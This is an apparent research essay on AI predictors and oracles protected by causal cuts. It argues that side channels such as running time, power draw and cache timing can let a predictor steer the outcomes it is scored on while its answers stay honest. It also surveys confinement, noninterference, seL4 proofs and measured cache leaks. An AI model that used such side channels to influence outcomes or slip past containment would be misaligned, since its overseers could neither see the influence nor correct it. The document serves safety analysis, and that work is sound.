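# Physical and computational side channels around a predictor's causal cut

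## Predictors, causal cuts and side channels

A predictor is a system intended only to answer questions about outcomes, such as a company's profit next year or a share price in three months. Its operators score its answers by comparing them with what happened. Some researchers in AI safety have proposed building very capable AI systems as predictors, reasoning that a machine that only answers questions has fewer ways to do harm than one that acts. But people read and respond to the answers, and their response can change the outcome that decides the predictor's score. Several designs address this with a causal cut, in which the designer draws a model of what causes what and removes from it the paths by which the answer could affect the outcome, so that the predictor gains nothing by influencing its readers.

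Besides producing an answer, a running computer takes time, draws power, gives off heat and radio waves, and writes to logs. Security engineers call these side channels, and a cut in the model does not change them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast. They call this influence performativity, and it can make a prediction more or less accurate. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that reports an empty road sends drivers onto it, so the road is no longer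 empty.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated 26 fictional companies, each of which earns a fixed profit if nobody publishes a forecast. If investors and consumers read a forecast, the company earns 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, a forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so publishing it makes it wrong. A forecast of 10.5 produces 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, and no other forecast comes true after publication. If the operators score the predictor on published forecasts, its best answer is therefore 10.5, and the company earns 75% more than it would have without a forecast.

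Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that a self-consistent forecast of this kind exists whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome agree. The curve may meet the diagonal at more than one point, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the outcome at any of them is good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of validity, but that such predictions are not always desirable. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives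 the example of a system that predicts a company's stock will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the system receives a perfect score.

There is some evidence that real firms' earnings respond to forecasts. When brokerage firms merge, they often fire analysts who duplicate each other's work, which can leave a company with more pessimistic or optimistic forecasters for reasons that plausibly have little to do with its business. Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, used 27 such mergers to estimate that a shift of one standard deviation in the forecast moved a firm's earnings by 1.04 standard deviations. The whole response came through accruals, which are accounting adjustments for revenue and expenses that the financial statements do not yet show, so managers apparently met the new forecasts more by adjusting the accounts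 than by changing the business. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found that firms that just meet Wall Street forecasts have lower growth in research spending. That would be an effect on the business itself, but Shore's evidence on research spending was mixed. Shore's estimate of a roughly one-for-one response is strikingly large and rests on a single source of variation, so the exact figure should not carry much weight, but it does make the 60% in the simulated economy look less extreme.

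*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can achieve this by learning, which means fitting conditions as they stand, or by steering, which means changing conditions to fit its predictions. A causal cut is meant to remove the reward for steering while keeping the reward for learning.

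### Graphs, paths and deleted arrows

In a causal graph, nodes stand for things that can vary and arrows stand for direct influence. In the graph for the published forecast, one arrow runs from Answer to Readers and another from Readers to Outcome. A fourth node, Condition, stands for the state of the company before publication. It has an arrow to Outcome and, because the predictor studies the company before answering, another to Answer. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as Answer to Readers to Outcome.

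*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses a simpler causal graph, with an arrow directly from the prediction to the outcome. Both graphs can be correct, because an influence is direct only relative to the nodes included, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. Adding the readers as a node replaces that arrow with two, one from the prediction to the readers and one from the readers to the outcome.

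Interventions give the arrows their meaning. Intervening on a node means setting its value directly, overriding whatever normally sets it and leaving everything else to run as usual. Suppose someone replaces the published 6 with a 9. Readers respond to the 9, and the profit becomes 4.2 + 5.4 = 9.6. The company's prior condition does not change, because no directed path leads from Answer to Condition.

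If we delete the arrow from Answer to Readers, the prank has no effect in the altered graph, and the profit is 6 whether the answer is 6, 9 or 900. The cut is attractive because it removes the answer's influence on the profit but still lets the answer be accurate, since the company's condition affects both.

When a safety designer deletes the arrow from Answer to Readers, the deletion applies only to the graph used to work out the predictor's score. Readers still respond to answers as they did before. In an ordinary causal graph, leaving out that arrow would mean that readers do not respond to answers.

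### Two designs

One way to use the deletion is a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen paths of the graph. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), the designer marks off a part of the world that the system should not use as a means to an end, estimates how that part would have developed under some default action, and scores the real action as though that part had developed that way.

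In their toy example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does so and gets 10. An agent with the path-specific objective is scored as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. For a profit forecast, the readers are the part to mark off. If the answer is scored against the profit the company would have made had readers seen some default, such as a blank page, the best answer is 6 again.

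People did read the forecast, so the blank-page profit has to come from a model or a simulation. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by occasionally hiding the answer. "Oracle" is the usual word for an AI confined to answering questions. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, a small random fraction of episodes are erasure events, in which no person ever sees the answer and an automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a reward. In every other episode, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading its answer, so all the reward comes from episodes in which nobody reads the answer.

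Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on this scheme in their simulated economy. Its error went to zero in the erased episodes but not in the published ones, where it kept predicting 6 for a company that earned 7.8 once people had read the forecast. Such an oracle accurately predicts what would have happened if its users had never seen the answer, rather than what will happen. Unlike the path-specific calculation, this cut is partly physical, because somebody has to make sure that an erased answer reaches no one.

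### Side channels and covert channels

In the textbook chapter *Side Channels*, the security engineer Ross Anderson defines a side channel as an accidental leak of information through a medium not designed or intended for communication. If the leak is deliberate, Anderson calls the route a covert channel. One of the chapter's examples of a side channel is a rise in pizza deliveries to people working late at the Pentagon, which reveals that a military operation is coming.

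FOX 5 DC's *What is the Pentagon Pizza Index?* relays a restaurant owner's account that the CIA ordered a record number of pizzas on the evening of August 1, 1990, hours before Iraq invaded Kuwait. This is weak evidence because it concerns a single night that the owner had good reason to remember afterwards. Apps now track the deliveries, and the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has joked about ordering lots of pizza on random nights "just to throw everybody off". Such orders would send deliberate false signals along a route that used to carry only accidental ones. If an officer had agreed with a friend outside that a dozen pizzas means "tonight", the officer would be using a covert channel in the full sense.

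The same switch can happen with computers. In 1972 Anderson learned to program on an IBM 1401. A radio in the machine room, tuned to the computer's clock frequency, gave a loud whistle that varied with the data. A schoolmate then wrote subroutines of different lengths that played a tune on the radio when called in the right order. The machine and the radio had not changed, but the schoolmate had chosen the computation for its effect on the radio.

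Anderson's definition concerns information because security engineers usually worry about secrets leaking. Anyone judging a predictor also has to worry about influence, so "side channel" needs to cover any route by which a computation affects or informs something outside it through a medium not meant for communication. The receiver is whatever responds, which may be a person, a program, a market, or a physical process that decodes nothing.

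### The arrow from the computation

Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly set hardware aside by assuming that the "boxing" of the oracle is perfect, meaning that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. The same assumption is implicit in the graph of the forecast, which has an arrow from the answer but none from the act of computing it. In the machine itself, both the answer and the computation affect the world.

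We can draw the second arrow by adding a node called Computation. One arrow runs from it to Answer, and another runs to a side effect such as Running time, then to a receiver and on to Outcome. Suppose the predictor spends ten minutes on most companies and four hours on one. A technician notices the machine is still busy, guesses that something unusual is happening at that company, and tells some investors. Deleting the arrow from Answer to Readers doesn't remove this path. An erasure event doesn't remove it either, because the technician never needed to see the answer. The leak can therefore change the profit in the episodes that the automatic system scores.

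Every causal model leaves things out, usually without harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gas grill model that includes the gas knob, the igniter and the flame but not the oxygen in the air. By convention, modellers assume that unlisted variables stay fixed at values that keep the equations right, and the oxygen around a grill generally does. But a predictor's running time and power draw vary with the computation that generates its answer. Farquhar and colleagues list finding the right graph as a difficulty of their method, because in real settings it is unclear how to divide up reality. In the comments on *Causality*, an introduction by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, a reader objects that something has to choose the variables before anyone can make a causal claim. The reply is that causality is indeed relative to that choice, but that this is usually fine in practice,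 given some care. For a predictor, modellers would have to take the same care with the hardware.

Side channels also make it easy to confuse three claims: that information leaves the computer, that the computer changes the outcome, and that the predictor has a reason to change it. The IBM 1401's whistle carried information out of the computer but didn't change any company's profits. A computer can also change an outcome without anyone learning anything. For example, if a computer is predicting how warm its machine room will be in an hour, the heat it produces while working on the prediction helps determine the temperature.

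*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows that a decision-maker can have an incentive to control a variable only if the causal graph contains a directed path from the decision, through that variable, to the score. A chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but it has no incentive to bring that about if none of its moves can. A decision-maker also has no incentive to produce an effect that never influences its score.

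An effect can therefore continue even after the incentive to cause it is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tried their objective on a simulated content recommender, treating users' tastes as the part of the world to protect. The objective slowed the drift in tastes but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they are shown.

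An incomplete graph can produce the opposite mistake. If running time can affect the profit through the technician, and the score depends on that profit, then a directed path runs from the computation to the score, and the predictor may have an incentive to run slowly. A graph without a Computation node cannot show that path, so anyone who applies Carey and colleagues' test to it will find no incentive.

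## What the cut promises and what it assumes

The proofs behind path-specific objectives and counterfactual oracles each start from a list of the ways a predictor can affect the world, then show that the predictor gains nothing by using them to change the outcome. Side channels give reason to doubt that the list is complete. Adding an arrow from the computation to the outcome shows which parts of each proof still hold.

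### The path-specific guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into the delicate state, Z, which the designer marks off, and the robust state, which is everything else. Here a is the action the system takes, ā is a default action, and Z(a) is how the delicate state develops after a. An ordinary system maximises the score U(a, Z(a)), in which the action counts both directly and through its effect on Z. A system with a path-specific objective maximises U(a, Z(ā)) instead.

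In the profit forecast, a is the published number, Z is the readers' response, and ā is a blank page. Suppose the score is minus the squared error, so the best possible score is 0. Under ordinary scoring, a forecast of 6 produces a profit of 7.8 and scores −3.24, while a forecast of 10.5 comes true and scores 0. The path-specific score compares both forecasts with the profit of 6 that would follow a blank page, so the forecast of 6 gets 0 and the forecast of 10.5 gets −20.25.

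Proving that this removes an incentive requires a definition of incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give one in *Agent Incentives*. Suppose a system is making its best decision, and we change only a variable X, to the value it would have had after some other decision. If the expected score changes, and does so for every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X. They prove that a graph allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to the score. Without that path, no set of numbers fitting the graph can produce the incentive. A path shows only that some set of numbers would, and the graph does not show how strong the incentive would be.

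Farquhar and colleagues apply this test in their Proposition 1. They delete the arrows into Z from both the action and the robust state, because the action could otherwise reach Z indirectly. No directed path then leads from the action to Z, so the altered graph allows no control incentive on Z. They also prove that, up to a constant, the score in the altered graph equals U(a, Z(ā)), which designers can calculate.

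All of this is relative to the graph the designer drew. In their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues say that an accurate graph should generally contain a directed path from X to Y whenever an outside intervention that changes X could affect Y. Modellers can leave out some variables to keep a diagram simple, but not a common cause that explains why two others are correlated. Once a side channel reaches the outcome, the computation is such a common cause, because it produces the answer and affects the outcome.

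*Agent Incentives* lists the need to know the causal relationships as a limitation, but adds that many of these relationships follow from the designer's own choices. This is somewhat reassuring about the arrow from the answer to the score, which the designer put there, but much less so about an arrow that runs through a power supply or a technician.

Someone also has to estimate Z(ā). Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating the delicate state under a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how it usually drifts, or freezing it at its current value. The estimate must not depend on anything downstream of the action, because that would restore the incentive. For a predictor, it also must not depend on anything downstream of the computation. The operators therefore have to record investors' mood before the run, because an hour after the computer starts, the technician may already have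 talked to them.

Beyond effects of a single time step, no experiment can measure a path-specific effect without further assumptions, so experiments cannot replace the model here. The state of the world after the first step influences the score both along paths the designer keeps and along paths the designer removes. An experimenter cannot send the new value down one path and the old value down the other, although a simulator can.

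Even with the right graph, the guarantee covers only motivated influence. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives use as a mallet. User tastes in their simulated recommender were not stable. One example is enough to prove a state unstable, but proving stability is an open problem. A share price might be stable against the ordinary operation of a data centre, but nobody could establish that from the graph.

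### The counterfactual oracle's guarantee

For the counterfactual oracle, let F be the outcome, o the answer and E the event that the answer is erased. The indicator I_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke set the reward to I_E·S(F,o), where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected outcome. A common choice for S is the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

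The argument then takes a few lines. Write 𝔼 for an expected value. Episodes without an erasure pay nothing, so only erased episodes matter, and the expected reward in one of those is

−Var(F | E, o) − (𝔼(F | E, o) − o)².

The variance term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the squared term measures how far the answer is from the average outcome. In an erased episode nobody reads the answer o, so changing o cannot change the outcome F. Hence 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every answer, and the variance does not depend on the answer either. The oracle can improve only the squared term, which is zero when o = 𝔼(F | E). Its best answer is therefore an honest estimate of what happens when nobody reads the answer.

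The simulation with 26 companies supports this only for a world in which the predictor can affect outcomes only through its answer. A formula set the profits, and no simulated investor could notice how long the network took, so the experiment could not have revealed a side channel.

The derivation assumes the same closed world. Armstrong and O'Rourke can infer "the oracle cannot affect the outcome" from "nobody reads the answer" because they assume perfect boxing. They also need an automatic scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate, and operators who do not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question.

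### An arrow from the computation to the outcome

Let c stand for the pattern of computation: how long the predictor runs, which parts of memory it uses, and how its power draw varies. Different patterns can produce the same answer, just as a clerk can add a column of figures from the top or the bottom. Suppose some receiver responds to c in a way that affects F. The graph then has an arrow from c to F.

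Now take an erased episode, keep the computation fixed and change only the answer. The outcome stays the same, because nobody reads the answer, so 𝔼(F | E, o, c) = 𝔼(F | E, c). The equation still holds for o. If we keep the answer fixed and change the computation, the receiver may respond differently, so 𝔼(F | E, c) need not equal 𝔼(F | E). For c, the equation fails. (Someone who merely compared records of erased episodes might find F varying with o even so, because the answer can carry traces of the computation behind it.)

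The expected reward in an erased episode becomes

−Var(F | E, c) − (𝔼(F | E, c) − o)².

For any given pattern, the best answer is still the average outcome, which reduces the squared term to zero but leaves the variance. A predictor with a side channel to the outcome can reduce that variance, unlike Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle.

Suppose that if the predictor runs pattern A, the company's profit will be either 40 or 60 million dollars, with equal chances. Pattern B takes much longer. The technician notices and worries some investors, who persuade the company to drop a risky contract, and the profit will be either 41 or 59 million. The best answer is 50 in both cases, but it misses by 10 under A and by 9 under B, so the variances are 100 and 81 and the best expected rewards are −100 and −81. If the operators erase one answer in a hundred, the averages over all episodes are −1 and −0.81,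 so B still has the higher expected reward. Hiding the answer therefore doesn't remove the incentive to choose B, and reading the answers wouldn't reveal the choice, because the predictor answers 50 both times.

The table adds a pattern C, which somehow raises profits by 100 million without making them more predictable. The last column uses a different scoring rule.

| Pattern | Possible profits | Best answer | Expected reward, −(F − o)² | Expected reward, 2Fo − o² |
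|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 or 60 | 50 | −100 | 2,500 |
| B | 41 or 59 | 50 | −81 | 2,500 |
| C | 140 or 160 | 150 | −100 | 22,500 |

Under squared error, C scores no higher than A. An accuracy score gives a correct answer full marks whatever the outcome, so shifting the average outcome does not in itself improve a predictor's score. A narrower spread of outcomes does improve it, because some of the error comes from chance, which no choice of answer can remove.

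With yes-or-no outcomes, the average determines the spread. If a merger has a 50% chance of going through, the best expected reward under squared error is −0.25. At 90% or 10%, it is −0.09. A predictor of the merger would score better if its computation pushed the chance towards either extreme, and it would gain equally from both.

The last column comes from a step in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper that treats two scoring rules as interchangeable. Their general formula for a proper scoring rule is g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any strictly convex function, meaning one that curves upwards. With g(o) = o² this gives 2Fo − o², which differs from minus the squared error only by the term F². They ignore this difference because the oracle has no influence over F², but it does have influence when there is an arrow from c to F. The same answers are still best under both rules, but the rules reward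 different computations. The shorter rule gives no extra reward for B and a large one for C, and its reward has no ceiling, whereas the reward under squared error can never exceed 0. An engineer who left out the F² term as irrelevant would therefore reward the predictor for large profits.

One of their other question formats has a similar property. The oracle names the most likely value of some quantity and gives its probability, and the best expected reward increases with that probability. This reward encourages the oracle to name the value that is most likely. If the computation can affect the quantity, the reward also encourages making one value more likely.

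All of this is consistent with the theory of scoring rules. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a rule as proper if, for every true distribution of outcomes, no forecast has a higher expected score than the true distribution. The definition only compares forecasts of the same distribution, so the best expected score can differ between distributions, as it does under squared error.

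Earlier work found the same weakness in published forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that strictly proper rules don't deter experts from manipulating the event they predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from the expert's belief. In the paper's simulations, the error was often more than 5–10%. A predictor that works through c would be harder to catch in one respect, because its best answer remains honest.

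*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers another way to deal with published forecasts, asking for predictions conditional on each action the reader might take. This assumes that a prediction affects the outcome only through the reader's reaction, so that fixing the reaction removes the effect. But fixing an investor's decision to buy doesn't stop the technician's rumour, which reaches the company by another route.

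The oracle's reward also depends on the computation having no influence over which answers are erased. In the example, the predictor expects −81 or worse in an erased episode and 0 in any other, so it would do best if erasures never happened. This incentive is harmless if a fair random draw decides the erasures. If the draw used timing noise from the same computer, the pattern of computation might affect it. Adding a large constant to the score would only reverse the incentive, so that the predictor did better with more erasures.

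### An unread answer or a computer that never ran

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a graph with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy, but only the counterfactual copy, where nobody reads it, affects the reward. Their graph has no node for the oracle's computation. If we add one, we have to decide whether it has an arrow into the counterfactual copy.

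It does if the baseline is that the answer goes unread, because the computer ran in both copies and only the readers behave differently. An erasure event actually produces this baseline, so pattern B keeps its advantage.

The alternative baseline is that the computation never ran, which removes the arrow from c to the counterfactual copy. Suppose the profit would have been 40 or 60 million with the computer switched off. An answer of 50 then earns an expected −100 whether the predictor uses A or B, so choosing B is no longer rewarded. But nobody can observe this baseline for the company in question. The operators need an answer to score, so the computer has to run, and anything it does could then affect the company's profit. They could leave the computer off for some other companies and build a model from those, but that would give up the real outcomes that erasure events provide.

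The designer of a path-specific objective chooses the default action, so the baseline can be either "publish a blank page" or "do not run". If the default is a blank page, any effect of running the computer becomes part of the background.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar choice in how it measures harm. Its predictor uses a fixed set of data to estimate the probabilities of statements. A guardrail compares the chance of a specified harm if the system releases its answer with the chance if it outputs "noprediction" instead, and withholds answers that raise the chance too much. The predictor has already done its computing in both cases, so if running the computer raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2% and releasing the answer added nothing, the measured increase would be zero.

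The training rules protect against side channels better than the measure of harm does. Training must not reward or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, and even the choice between saved versions of the predictor must be based on the fixed data. If those data were complete before the computer started, pattern B could not improve the score, and the designers could know this without listing the side channels. However, later outcomes may enter the data for a future training run, so one predictor's side effects can become part of its successor's training data.

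Both baselines make the answers less useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking an AI what would happen if its output were immediately deleted, which it calls a virtual sandbox. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer knows the premise is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer may not match what happens, as when the oracle predicts 6 for a company that goes on to earn 7.8. Heitzig would rather let the answer influence people and have a fixed mathematical rule determine the set of values the oracle reports, so that the oracle can't choose between self-fulfilling answers. The rule doesn't constrain how the oracle computes those values.

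The objection is fair, and it applies slightly more to the baseline in which the computer never ran, because that world differs from the reader's in one more way. For most questions, I expect publication to matter far more than running time or heat, so the extra loss of accuracy should be small.

### Erasure inside the planning model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moves the erasure from the real world to a planning world, which the oracle builds from a learned model of its surroundings. In the planning world, people always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would best match events there and displays that answer on the real screen, so the operators never have to hide an answer.

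This makes learning harder, because the oracle has to predict how people respond to a blank screen and its records contain no blank screens. Holtman notes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures would solve this by adding some to the records. Another option is to learn from past occasions when the screen displayed the answer to an unrelated question, which told people as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

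In Holtman's diagrams, the computer doing the planning affects its surroundings only through its chosen action, which for the oracle is the text on the screen. The learned model might still include details of that computer's hardware, which affects whether a planner could find a side channel. The guarantee still holds inside the planning world, because the oracle compares every candidate answer there with the same blank-screen future. Its choice of answer affects how well the answer matches that future but doesn't change the future itself.

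Real outcomes affect the system again through learning. Someone has to check the learned model against records of what happened, and the computer was running while those records accumulated. If one version of the system made events around it slightly more predictable, its model would fit the records slightly better, and developers who kept the best-fitting version would be selecting for that side effect.

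### Three different claims

The claim that a predictor "has no incentive to influence the outcome" can mean that it has none within the model. Proposition 1, the derivation for the counterfactual oracle and Holtman's planning world all establish the claim in this sense, and a reader can check it from the graph and the proof without examining the computer that runs the predictor.

It can also mean that the predictor has no incentive under real scoring, so that the number used to train or select it does not improve when its computation changes the outcome. In the profit example, the oracle has no incentive within a model that leaves out c, yet it gains 19 points per erased episode by switching from A to B. To check this claim, an engineer has to trace where the score's inputs come from and when they were recorded. A missing arrow does not matter if a path-specific score comes entirely from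 a simulator and from data recorded before the run, because a side channel cannot raise that score, even if the designer never thought about side channels. It does matter if the score also uses a profit figure measured after the run, since a side channel can then raise it.

None of these designs guarantees that the predictor has no effect at all on the outcome, though some readers may take the statement that way. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly disclaim such a guarantee. If the predictor had no effect, the score would have no influence to reward, and leaving out the arrow would not be a mistake.

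## Computer isolation that was proved in a model and leaked in hardware

For about fifty years, computer security engineers have worked on a problem much like enforcing the missing arrow from the computation. They want to run one program without letting it pass information to another. For at least one operating system, they have proved in a detailed model that the program cannot pass this information. But on real processors, researchers have measured information leaking through hardware that the model left out. Causal cuts for predictors have had far less testing, so this history is the closest available precedent.

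### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The customer wants the program's results but doesn't want the data to reach the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a program that computes the wrong thing leaves evidence in its output, but a leak generally doesn't. The predictor in the profit example is similar, because it answers 50 whichever pattern of computation it uses.

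The program could write the data to a file that the program's owner can read. Lampson also listed subtler methods. Even a bill with a restricted format could carry a few bits or tens of bits. On systems that stop one program from writing to a file while another has it open, the confined program can open a file to send a 1 and close it to send a 0, and the owner reads each bit by trying to write to the file. The program can also vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, while the owner watches how fast a second program runs on the same machine. As long as this last effect isn't zero, a suitable code can send information through it reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

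Lampson called the files and file locks storage channels, the bill a legitimate channel, and the effect on the machine's speed a covert channel, meaning one not intended for information transfer at all. Because this definition depends on what a channel is intended for, it also fits the accidental leaks that Anderson calls side channels.

To confine a program, the operating system's designers have to list every channel through which it could leak information and block each one. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treated his examples as a complete list only for the sake of argument. They were all leaks to other programs, so they did not include channels such as radio emission.

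Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance what the program would put into the covert channels. The operating system would enforce the decision by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. According to a Purdue University lecture, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the timing channels would mean giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users can also tell the time outside the system. The technician who notices a predictor running for four hours can do this with a watch. Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

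### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a precise version of the requirement, called noninterference. It applies to domains, which are groups of programs that the system keeps separate. SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, describes one domain as noninterfering with another if none of the first domain's actions can influence what is later visible to the second.

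Call the domain with the secrets High and the other domain Low. Let w be a sequence of actions by both, let purge(w) be the same sequence with High's actions deleted, and let out(w) be what Low sees at the end. High does not interfere with Low if

out(w) = out(purge(w))

for every sequence w. The counterfactual oracle's guarantee has the same form, with the answer in place of High's actions and the expected outcome in place of Low's view.

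Whether the equation holds depends on what the modeller includes in out(w). Suppose High works for either two or three seconds, depending on a secret, and then Low prints "done". The equation holds if out(w) contains only Low's text but fails if it also contains the time on Low's clock, although the machine is the same in both cases.

*Noninterference*, another lecture in the same Purdue University course, separates the model, which describes the system, from the policy, which states the security requirement. Verification shows that the system as modelled satisfies the policy, but it cannot show that the model includes everything relevant in the machine. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* calls the proper treatment of causal factors in such models "very tricky" and concludes that it requires making programs explicit inputs to the system. For a predictor, the model would have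 to include the computation as well as the answer.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which program runs and which memory it can use. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that it can keep information from flowing between domains except where its configuration permits. A computer checked the proof, which applies to the kernel's actual 8,830 lines of C code. The work took about 51 person-months, on top of roughly 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the code matches its specification.

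The theorem compares two possible states of the machine that match on some domain p, the scheduler, and every domain that has permission to send information to p. They may differ in anything else, including other domains' secrets. After any number of steps from each, the resulting states still match on p. This is a counterfactual claim, much like the twin network that Everitt and colleagues drew for the counterfactual oracle.

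The proof was a very good way to find channels among the variables in its model. For example, seL4 deletes an object when its last reference disappears, so a program could delete its own reference and find out whether another domain still held one. Nobody had explicitly considered this route before, although some of the people involved had worked with seL4 for years. Murray and colleagues closed it by requiring a spare copy of each such reference where no domain can reach it.

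Murray and colleagues' model of seL4 included memory, processor registers and a count of timer ticks, but no finer measure of time. They acknowledged this and named timing channels that certainly existed in seL4, including shared caches. A program could also delay the next one by making a request to the kernel just before its turn ended. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) describes the seL4 verification as having no concept of time, so it cannot support any claim about timing channels.

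The proof also assumed that the hardware matched the model. Murray and colleagues imagined someone moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgetting to clear them between domains. Programs could pass data through those registers, yet the proof might still succeed, because the kernel never reads them and the model would omit them.

### The leaks on real processors

*The Last Mile*, by Cock, Ge and colleagues, reports 2,000 hours of observations of two timing channels on seL4. One leaked information through a processor's cache and the other through the running time of OpenSSL, an encryption library, which an attacker could measure remotely.

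A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. It affects how quickly a program runs but not what the program computes, so a specification can omit it and still describe every result correctly. To use the cache as a channel, a receiver fills part of it with its own data, waits while the sender runs, and then times how long each item takes to read again. A slow read means the sender's activity pushed that item out.

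In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) tried this on seL4 with an Intel processor. They arranged the two programs' memory so that their data never competed for space in the shared cache, but both programs still used the same copy of the kernel. The sender transmitted one of four symbols by making one of three requests to the kernel or staying idle. Two of the requests caused the receiver 500 to 700 cache misses, while the third request and idling caused 200 to 600. The receiver learned an average of 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. The channel's capacity was presumably higher, since *Time Protection* notes that a more complicated code could make it more efficient.

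With their remedy, time protection, the operating system stops programs from affecting each other's timing. It divides the large caches between domains and gives each domain its own copy of the kernel. The caches inside a processor core are too small to divide, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches domains. Clearing takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data. This variation would itself be a timing channel, so the kernel always waits for the longest time clearing could take.

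With separate kernels, the channel fell from 0.79 bits to 0.6 millibits (thousandths of a bit) per use. Ge and colleagues count anything below one millibit as closed or negligible, which is reasonable for most purposes. But if the estimate is accurate, 0.6 millibits every two milliseconds is still 0.3 bits per second, or about 26,000 bits a day.

They also measured channels through individual parts of the Intel processor. To see how large an estimate could arise by chance, they shuffled the receiver's measurements 100 times, which removed any real relation to the sender's actions. The last column gives the resulting threshold, and all figures are in millibits per use.

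| Part of the processor | No protection | Time protection | Threshold for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Level 1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Address translation buffer | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Level 2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

Time protection removed most of the leakage, but the level 2 cache still leaked well above its threshold. A figure at or below the threshold means only that the experiment found no evidence of a leak. Ge and colleagues point out that sampled data cannot prove there is none.

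### Adding time to the proof

Ordinary Intel and Arm processors were part of the difficulty because they gave the operating system no way to reset some of their hidden state. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Nils Wistoff and colleagues introduced a processor instruction that clears the vulnerable state and makes the time taken to switch programs independent of what ran before. They added it to an open-source processor design based on RISC-V, a free alternative to the Intel and Arm instruction sets.

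Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, then worked on a proof for hardware of this kind. They couldn't model the caches exactly, because manufacturers deliberately leave the details unspecified. Instead, they kept a list of every memory address the kernel might touch while working for a domain, and allowed for any sequence of accesses to those addresses. Under their theorem, if the kernel touches only the current domain's addresses and switches domains correctly, and the hardware meets certain requirements, then the hidden state a program can observe contains no other domain's secrets.

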